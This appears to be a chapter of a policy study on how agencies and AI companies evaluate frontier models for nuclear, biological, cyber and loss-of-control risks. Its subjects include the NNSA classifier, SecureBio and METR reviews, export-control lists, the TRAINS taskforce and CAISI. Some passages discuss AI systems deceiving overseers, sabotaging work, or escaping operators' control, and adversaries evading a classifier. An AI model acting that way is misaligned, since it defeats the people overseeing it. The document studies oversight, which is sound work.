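In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier marked the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign.

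The three figures also imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate (3.8 per cent) equals the miss rate (5.2 per cent) multiplied by the harmful share of the test. In a set of about 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to three or four per cent.

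Such a rate would matter a great deal in real use, where nearly everyone asking about nuclear matters is harmless. Suppose Claude had a million conversations on nuclear topics and 100 of them were worrying. A classifier that caught 95 per cent of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged one per cent of the rest would raise about 95 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

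Anthropic saw a mild version of this. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The company reports that the classifier still performed well on real traffic, but the one correct detection it describes involved its own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know that the classifier was running. The example shows that the classifier works on people who type what it looks for, which a patient adversary would try to avoid doing.

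The artificial prompts and the classifier both drew on NNSA, which supplied the indicators and the examples and then checked the labels. High scores on such a test mean that Anthropic reproduced NNSA's judgement faithfully, which was the main engineering problem. They do not show whether NNSA's list covers the ways a real weapons programme would use a chatbot, and nobody outside the agency can check this. The scores also do not measure uplift. The classifier judges the topic and apparent purpose of a conversation, so the scores would be the same even if the model gave useless answers to every worrying question.

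### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the whole exercise achieves almost nothing. The institute's summary of her view calls the promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. A language model is only as good as its training data, she argues, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument also casts doubt on the red-teaming, because if the model had no secrets to reveal, testers who found none learned little about whether they had asked the right questions.

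Anthropic replied in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article (Gault 2025), that it builds such safeguards for the risks of future models. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, which has followed nuclear policy since 1945, took a similar view in the article. Current models did not worry him much in most cases, but he said nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years.

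A better reply comes from the secrecy rules, which caution that the open literature may contain information that is still classified, because an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically lift the classification. A model trained on a large part of the internet may therefore have been exposed to Restricted Data, and its developer has no way of knowing, because cleared people are not allowed to point it out. Neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can check the premise that Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

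People can also work out secrets by combining harmless pieces of information. In 1979 the Energy Department went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the activist Howard Morland. Morland had worked from public sources, but the government claimed that the result was Restricted Data, and a judge granted a temporary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material. In the 1960s, Livermore had asked a few young physicists without access to weapons secrets to design a bomb from open sources, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Their work took skill and time, and an AI model could one day provide some of that skill and reduce the time needed.

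Khlaaf makes a stronger case about how much the exercise matters. If physicists could produce a credible design in the 1960s without any secrets, the main barrier was always the fissile material, which a chatbot filter does not protect. The NNSA work may be a sensible precaution against one of the smaller parts of the nuclear danger. It produced a working safeguard early because a capable agency had clear authority over the subject, which is some evidence for the institutional explanation of how AI policy developed.

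### Biology and chemistry have many judges

Officials keep some biological and chemical secrets, including records of old weapons programmes and intelligence about who is trying to make which weapons. But no law makes biological knowledge secret from the moment it is created, and most of what a weapon-maker would need has ordinary uses in medicine or industry. The people who can recognise a dangerous answer from a model work in universities, hospitals, companies and small non-profits as well as in government.

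These people can write the answer key themselves. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, created the Virology Capabilities Test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public benchmarks in AI companies' biological testing. Such benchmarks are sets of questions with fixed answers that a computer can mark. By Epoch's count, they made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anyone who knows the field can judge whether the published sample questions are good.

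Outsiders can also disagree with officials in public. A year after the CWMD Office's reassuring finding, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. It called for benchmarks based on the sequence of tasks such a person would have to complete. The claim is open to dispute, because guiding someone through a task on paper is different from getting them through it in a laboratory. But other biologists can dispute it without a security clearance, which they could not do with NNSA's findings on Claude.

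The openness also made common reporting standards possible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks, including what a test covers, how the company ran it, and how the result affected its decisions. The eight people who wrote it worked at non-profits, at a university institute or independently, and none came from a government agency.

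Secret knowledge therefore explains the state's role in nuclear testing much better than it explains the priority of CBRN as a whole. Biden's order concentrated on biology, although the government had no monopoly on knowledge there. Companies now know more than governments about how people use AI models. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a report on biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Over 30 days the company had found about 35 research efforts with potentially worrying activity. The five cases it described in detail involved working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether any of them intended harm. The company wrote that AI providers have a view of real-world use that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a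 source of intelligence, but it does have access to the conversations.

### What SecureBio could see

Biology is largely open, but companies keep some of what they know about their own models private. Anthropic, for example, publishes regular risk reports and leaves some material out of the public versions. Some of these omissions are sensible, since a list of the weak points in a company's filters would help attackers. However, readers cannot tell whether the missing material supports the reports' conclusions.

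In 2026 Anthropic let SecureBio read the full chemical and biological section of its February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called its review the first of its kind, in a description included in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a digest of recent writing on biosecurity. In the report section, Anthropic treats the production of novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat from its other chemical and biological scenario, and sets out its safeguards and overall assessment of the risk for each.

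A later review done without such access shows why it matters. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from 2026, could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Working only from public evidence, the reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to be able to do so, but they could not settle several questions that affected how confident to be. Much of the case rested on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in a test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the model's resources, which might have made the model look weaker than it was. They wrote that it was difficult to be certain without more information.

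A reviewer with the unredacted material could have asked Anthropic how many experts took part and what happened when the model had a larger budget. The reviewers wanted this arrangement for every major release. They cited SecureBio's work as the example, because SecureBio had access to all the non-public data behind a decision and got answers to its follow-up questions. They also complained that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of this kind for Mythos 5.1.

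Even full access has a limit, as became visible in August when Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report that its biological filters had been off since May 2025 on the platforms its contractors used to rate and test models. The gap lasted 11 months and covered nearly 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The same setting had switched off alert logging, so there was no record to check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic then had another model reread every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

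Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". It had discovered the problem only after publishing the February report, so SecureBio could not have found it by reading the missing pages, though an inspector with access to the systems might have.

### Loss of control has no secret answer key

The government has no equivalent of Restricted Data for the danger that a model escapes its operators' control. Cleared physicists can answer questions about warheads, but nobody knows for certain whether a given model would deceive its overseers if it had the chance. The best evidence comes from training records, internal experiments, and the observations of staff who use the model every day. In 2023 a few laboratories held nearly all of this evidence and employed most of the people who could interpret it. Agencies had their own classified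 material for testing cyber skills, but they had none on loss of control that a company needed to consult.

Outside scrutiny of this danger has therefore depended on the companies' consent. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence mostly clear but in need of further analysis in places. METR again saw non-public material for its second review, which was harsher. Anthropic's February report had argued that the catastrophic risk from a model automating research and development was very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then published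 an updated review alongside the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

METR gained its access without a security clearance, a statute or a government agency behind it, and its criticism has appeared in public, while NNSA's has not. Private evaluators have sometimes had better access for testing loss-of-control risks than for testing weapons risks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to examine for risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no such arrangement for chemical and biological weapons. METR's position is weaker than NNSA's, however, because its access depends on Anthropic's invitation. NNSA had leverage because the law required it to refuse to confirm answers and Anthropic had no other source. If Anthropic stopped sharing internal material with METR, no secrecy law would give METR similar leverage.

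## Export-control lists as a pattern for AI rules

Governments have secrecy rules for what weapons scientists know and export-control lists for the goods a weapon-maker has to buy. Exporters had been checking valves, furnaces and germ cultures against these lists for decades. When American officials first restricted the hardware behind AI, in 2022, they did so by adding entries to one of the lists.

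### How a control list works

Export controls on weapons-related goods usually have four parts. A list entry names an item, and a technical parameter, such as size or accuracy, determines which versions of it are controlled. Anyone exporting a controlled version must apply for a licence. A catch-all rule covers unlisted goods bound for a weapons programme.

| List | Who keeps it | What is on it | What follows |
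|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger List | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Goods made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors | International inspection, as a condition of supply |
| Nuclear dual-use list | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Industrial goods that could also help make a nuclear explosive, such as certain machine tools | A licence from the exporter's government |
| Common control lists | Australia Group | Chemicals, germs, toxins and related equipment | A licence from the exporter's government |
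| Commerce Control List | US Commerce Department | Dual-use goods from both groups' lists, and many other sensitive goods | A US licence, depending on the item and destination |
| Select-agent list | US health and agriculture departments | Dangerous germs and toxins | Registration and security checks for laboratories in the United States |

The two international groups are informal clubs of exporting countries with no founding treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group first met in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients bought abroad. Members agree on the list entries, and each government then writes them into its own law. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) marks entries taken from international groups with a code letter,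 such as A for the Australia Group.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* explains that the Trigger List got its name because the transfer of an item on it triggers safeguards, meaning international inspection. The transfer is a trigger in the strict sense because officials can observe it and the response is fixed in advance.

Catch-all rules cover items that the lists miss. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), members should require authorisation for any unlisted item that may be intended for a nuclear explosive. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences for the US Commerce Department, has an equivalent rule for chemical and biological weapons, *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological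 weapons end-uses*. Exporters need a licence for any item within the bureau's jurisdiction if they know it will be used for such weapons, and none of the usual exceptions apply. The rule once covered only certain countries of concern, but the bureau's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it to the whole world.

The select-agent list, by contrast, governs possession inside the country. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed germ must register, and the FBI checks the people who will have access to it. Export rules are broader. The University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals* says researchers need a licence to send any quantity of a listed material abroad, even a weakened strain.

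### The 20-litre fermenter

A fermenter is a tank for growing microorganisms or cells under controlled conditions. Drug companies use fermenters to make vaccines and antibiotics, and a weapons programme could use one to grow germs. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covers fermenters that hold at least 20 litres and don't release aerosols. Members lowered the minimum size from 100 litres at a meeting in Paris in June 2002, and the United States followed a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Understandings Reached at the June 2002 Australia Group* (2003).

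An American company that receives an order for a 50-litre fermenter from a vaccine institute in a country outside the Australia Group would find the machine under entry 2B352 of the Commerce Control List and apply for a licence. Officials must refuse if they judge that the sale would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. They consider the stated use, any record of secret purchases by the buyer, and the risk that somebody will divert the machine. After a refusal, the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require other members to consult the United States before selling an essentially identical machine to the same buyer.

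If the institute orders a 10-litre fermenter instead, the entry does not apply. The exporter still needs a licence if it knows the buyer is working on a weapon. The Australia Group also recommends that governments alert manufacturers to smaller fermenters, particularly when a customer orders many at once.

The Australia Group's 20-litre limit is arbitrary, since a 19-litre tank can also be misused and nearly all 50-litre tanks make something useful. The limit works because officials can read a tank's volume from its specification sheet, and because exceeding it only prompts them to look into the buyer. The group publishes four of the factors its members weigh before adding an item to the list: whether anyone has used or sought the item for these weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether controlling it would hinder the spread of weapons, and whether the control is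 practical to enforce.

Control lists can also include software. In 2021 the United States adopted an Australia Group decision on software for machines that assemble DNA. The entry, which Visual Compliance's *Commerce Control List* (2021) reproduces, covers software "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". It defined software by what it can do two years before Biden's order defined AI models by their dangerous abilities. But the entry applies only to software for a listed machine, and the Australia Group exempts software already in the public domain.

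### Four borrowings

The entry for AI chips follows the fermenter entry most closely. In October 2022 the Commerce Department added advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It also required licences for goods bound for supercomputers and chip factories in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). The new controls combined a named item, a performance limit, a licence requirement and an end-use rule. Like the fermenter limit, the performance limit needed revision. Nvidia designed a chip for the Chinese market that fell just below it, and the bureau changed the formula a year after the original rule.

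The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the controls by citing "military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction", and human rights abuses. Weapons of mass destruction were one of several reasons, and probably not the main one. The rule on chemical and biological end uses applies to every country because a secret programme could be anywhere, whereas the 2022 restrictions used the form of weapons control to compete with a rival power, China. The chip entries were still in force in January 2026, when the bureau began to consider applications for some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

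Executive Order 14110 used numerical thresholds, as export-control lists do, but required companies to report rather than obtain a licence. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in nearly 12 days and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

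The biological threshold was much lower because models of proteins and genes are small and specialised. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the general threshold but ten times the biological one. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order four months later.

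The general computing threshold survived in later laws, but the lower one for biological models did not. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26 operations to define which models it covers, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The biological threshold was the one tied to an existing weapons category, so that tie does not seem to be what makes a rule last.

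The Commerce Department went as far as requiring an export licence for some model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced controls on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The limit was again 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, much as public-domain software is exempt from the Australia Group's list.

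The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so no company ever had to apply for a licence to export weights under it. The same day, the Commerce Department issued a policy statement that relied on the older end-use rules, including the weapons catch-all, which was still available. The department warned that exporters might need a licence for chips if they knew a customer would use them to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence, in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

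The fourth borrowing is the screening of synthetic DNA, which began before the concern about AI. Since 2010, federal guidance had advised companies that make DNA to order to compare the sequences customers requested with the select-agent list and, for foreign customers, with the Commerce Control List. The guidance thus applied a list of germs to DNA sequences. Biden's order sought to make screening more systematic, with official criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and a process for reporting concerns to law enforcement.

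Of the four, this one most resembles ordinary export control because it involves a supplier, a buyer and a parcel. Comparison with known organisms works best on sequences that resemble something already on the list, but AI tools can design proteins that resemble nothing in nature. The order partly recognised this problem by requiring "ongoing identification" of risky sequences. Because the 2024 framework had not been replaced, American sellers were still screening voluntarily in August 2026.

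### A model in place of the fermenter

If the vaccine institute asks an American developer for a general-purpose AI model instead of a fermenter, even the first step, finding the item on a list, is difficult, because the danger lies in what the model may be able to do, which no specification sheet records. Unlike a fermenter's volume, a model's abilities can grow after release, when somebody trains it further or connects it to other software. Biden's order allowed for this by including models that could easily be modified to gain dangerous abilities, which made its definition more accurate but much harder to apply.

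Training computation gets round the problem by providing a number, but it measures effort and is a poor guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount needed for some dangerous skill starts at 4 × 10^26 operations and halves every year, it falls to 5 × 10^25 after three years. A model with that skill would then be below the order's 10^26 threshold and just as dangerous. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it replies, which the training total does not include. And a small model trained on the right biological data may pose a greater biological risk than a huge one trained on web pages, which is why the order needed its second threshold.

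Licensing is also harder to apply to models than to equipment. Selling a 50-litre fermenter to a vaccine institute doesn't give a terrorist one too. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive, and whoever receives it can make perfect copies. If the developer publishes the file, there is no buyer to investigate. Most customers of closed models never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet and get answers back, so a licence on the weights would not cover the use that worries biosecurity officials most.

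The catch-all rule transfers better, at least for closed models, because it depends on what the exporter knows. A company that runs its own model can see what its customers type, whereas the maker of a fermenter usually learns nothing about it after delivery. Anthropic's September 2026 report on possible biological misuse came from this kind of observation. But what customers type may not reveal what they intend, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can't see what people type into copies they run themselves.

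Lists also cover only hazards that somebody has already named, and updating them is slow. The lower fermenter limit took a year to get from the Paris meeting into American law. In December 2024, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put into effect decisions that the Australia Group had been making since its 2023 meetings. Such delays matter little for steel tanks, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in the same period.

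The Australia Group has not tried to list AI models, although it has four decades of practice, a standing panel of experts and a mandate that covers biological weapons. At its June 2026 meeting in Paris, members discussed AI among other emerging technologies and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). They updated the common control lists, but their statement mentions no entry for AI. The Commerce Department, which did write AI entries, also had China and the wider technology race to consider.

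There is still a good case for crude parameters because outsiders can check them. An auditor who knows the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran can estimate a model's training computation within a reasonable margin. Developers can work it out before training begins, early enough to warn the government, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. The 20-litre fermenter limit is similarly easy to check, though it isn't meant to mark the point where danger starts.

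The strength of this argument depends on what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. If the developer only has to file a report, catching some harmless models creates a little extra paperwork. The threshold still misses dangerous small models, though regulators can lower it or add another, as they did with the biological threshold. If the consequence is a refused licence, a threshold that is a poor proxy for danger blocks legitimate trade while letting real hazards through. Executive Order 14110 used its thresholds to require reports. The weights rule used the same 10^26 threshold for licensing, where the case for it was weaker.

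### Loss of control and the missing buyer

Control lists were of very little use against AI systems evading human control. A system that escapes its operators needs no rare material, only the same chips, electricity and data as one that stays under control. Officials have no buyer to vet, because nobody is trying to obtain a system that escapes control. There may be no export either, since the system could escape inside the developer's own data centre before the company has sold anything.

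Runaway AI is a poor fit for the Australia Group's criteria for listing an item. No weapons programme has a history of seeking it, and nobody can say which item to restrict to prevent it without restricting the whole industry. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, left the subject aside in a 2024 report on open models. A footnote in NTIA's *Glossary* calls evasion of control an "as-yet speculative risk", mainly because AI agents at the time could not carry out complex tasks independently. The agency concluded that it could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth". Its view of what agents can do is already out of date, as they have since become far more capable.

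The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, argues that export controls fit AI risks poorly in general, because the controls were designed for separate technologies and the risks emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. This is mostly right for loss of control, but advanced chips are a separate technology that few companies make, and every frontier model needs computation. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore covers both a model that might deceive its operators and one that might help a poisoner, and nobody has to decide which is more worrying. Executive Order 14110 did this in a small way, since its reporting threshold also applied to tests for self-replication.

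The select-agent list may be a better precedent than the export lists, because it regulates work inside laboratories and not only what leaves them. Registered laboratories must plan for accidental release as well as theft, even though their staff mean no harm. A comparable rule for AI would apply to developers during training and testing, before any sale. But the health and agriculture departments can write the select-agent list because they know which germs to put on it. For AI, officials would need to identify the models that require containment, and the amount of computation used to train a model indicates only its size.

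## How agencies came to test models together

Governments could use a threshold to choose which models to examine, but the knowledge needed to examine them was scattered across several departments, and some of it was secret. Weapons officials had a standing practice for such cases, which Americans call the interagency process. Departments share a task, with a lead agency and agreed roles.

### The routine that weapons officials already had

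If a caller claimed to have hidden a canister of nerve agent in an American railway station, the FBI would take charge. The Army has experts on nerve agents, the intelligence agencies might know the caller's group, and local hospitals would have to treat any victims. A presidential directive of June 1995, three months after the Tokyo subway attack, confirmed the FBI as lead agency for terrorist threats inside the country and left the aftermath to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The FBI cannot give the Army orders, but its lead role settles who calls the agencies together.

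The FBI then asks specialists in other departments, often in a conference call, to judge whether the caller could do what he claims. If the threat is nuclear, the Energy Department does much of the judging. The conference call is of little use unless the participants have security clearances and know one another's offices, so departments lend each other cleared staff.

Agencies also rehearse their responses to attacks. In May 2000, federal, state and local officials took part in TOPOFF (short for "top officials"), an exercise that simulated an outbreak of plague in Denver and a chemical attack in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. In Denver, participants tried to run the response through crowded conference calls, and it was often unclear who could make a decision.

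AI testing needed a similar arrangement, because a single model may know something about germs, warheads and computer intrusion.

### The division of testing in 2024

The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between government and industry. On 24 October, President Biden settled which agency would test for which danger in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The institute became the companies' main contact and led the unclassified tests. Agencies with secret knowledge were to add classified tests.

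| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA), ready within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | The same, ready within 120 days |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | A joint roadmap within 210 days and an Energy Department pilot within 270 |
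| Models acting on their own ("system autonomy") | AI Safety Institute | No agency assigned |

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, already had an AI Security Center to do the cyber work. NNSA, which had been testing Claude since April, was to build facilities that could run tests using Restricted Data. It had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model at a suitable classification level. The Energy Department would report to the President at least once a year and recommend whether to correct anything the tests had found.

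Chemical and biological testing moved more slowly. Biden asked the Energy Department, DHS and the institute for a plan before any classified testing, and the plan had to include safeguards to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development". The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so secret tests of how far a model can help design a germ could look to a foreign intelligence service like a weapons programme. The nuclear laboratories don't have this problem, because the United States openly designs nuclear weapons. The nuclear side had a deadline for its first results while the biological side was still working out what it could properly do, which is the kind of difference the institutional explanation predicts.

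The memorandum also covered autonomy. The institute had 180 days to test at least two unreleased models, if companies cooperated. The tests were to cover several abilities, including whether the models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the making of other dangerous models. Biden also told the institute to write guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities, but for that he named only biological and chemical weapons and cyber operations.

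Every testing task with a deadline in the memorandum fell due after Biden left office. The shortest deadline, 120 days, expired on 21 February 2025, a month into Trump's term. Whether the division of labour lasted would therefore depend on the new administration.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after the election, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate the work. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that the institute's future was in doubt because Trump had promised to repeal the order it was based on.

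The institute chaired the taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's chief AI office; the Energy Department; DHS, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's 2024 announcement of the same title names the ten national laboratories that joined, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The FBI and the State Department were not among the first members, though both have weapons offices. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

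Its subjects were radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, with room for others. Autonomy was not on the list, though Biden had assigned that subject to the institute four weeks earlier. Each of the listed subjects already belonged to at least one of the founding agencies, but none of those agencies had a long-standing mission to study AI systems that evade control.

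The taskforce's design would have been familiar to anyone from a weapons office. It had a chair that convened the others, members who contributed specialists and facilities, and a plan for joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. But red-teaming tests the model, not how officials respond to an attack that has already begun, as exercises like TOPOFF do. A year later, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still called for regular rehearsals with companies and non-profits. It also recommended making the renamed institute the government's lead agency for AI risks, which suggests that chairing the taskforce had not given the institute that authority.

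### What Trump's officials kept

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look into malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security".

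The three named risks were nonetheless the ones that Biden's memorandum had put first in the institute's testing. Both lists left out nuclear weapons because the Energy Department tested for those. The change of party altered the institute's name and much of its language but very little of this part of its work, partly because offices for it already existed and partly because the word "demonstrable" favoured dangers that already had tests.

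Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also kept the arrangement. It recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that had expertise in cyber and CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives) risks. Its biosecurity section also called for CAISI and the security agencies to build such evaluations and keep them up to date. The plan did not set a test result at which a developer would have to hold back a model.

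On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new priorities. Tom's Hardware counted these five companies as every major American frontier laboratory, though that leaves out Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

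Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026). A refusal shows only that the filter worked on that question, so testers need a version that answers to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the filter. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations through TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft also agreed to work with government scientists on tests for unexpected behaviour, which is closer to loss of control than most of CAISI's mandate is.

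### What CAISI publishes

Few of those evaluations are public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. CAISI's results on unreleased American models mostly stay with the government and the developer.

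Then, in June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

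CAISI has been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it is still industry's main point of contact, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. It also still publishes on methods. In October 2026 it issued voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

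### A trigger built on hacking

Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model". It gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA.

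A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. While a model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as covered.
2. Officials compare its hacking ability with the secret threshold.
3. If it is over the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The two sides choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

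The developer can decline at any stage. Trump's order bars the use of this section of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The trigger is clear compared with most earlier American measures, and a named official decides whether a model has met it. But the test measures only hacking, so the measure would not cover a model that was mediocre at breaking into computers but very good at guiding a novice towards a pathogen. CAISI could still test such a model for biological risk if the developer had signed an agreement, but no published threshold would require anyone to act on the results.

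The agencies involved changed as the subject shifted to cyber. Biden's memorandum had given the Energy Department a leading part. The section of Trump's order on frontier models does not name the department, and it mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only among those to consult. The Treasury, which supervises banks, took a leading role. Cyber policy also had strong institutions, so the order fits the idea that governments take up risks that existing offices are ready to handle. It fits less well with the idea that weapons offices gave CBRN a lasting lead. Those offices were still testing models when Anthropic's Mythos showed what a model could do in hacking, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos prompted the White House to consider a pre-release review. New evidence of a capability appears to have made cyber the leading concern within months.

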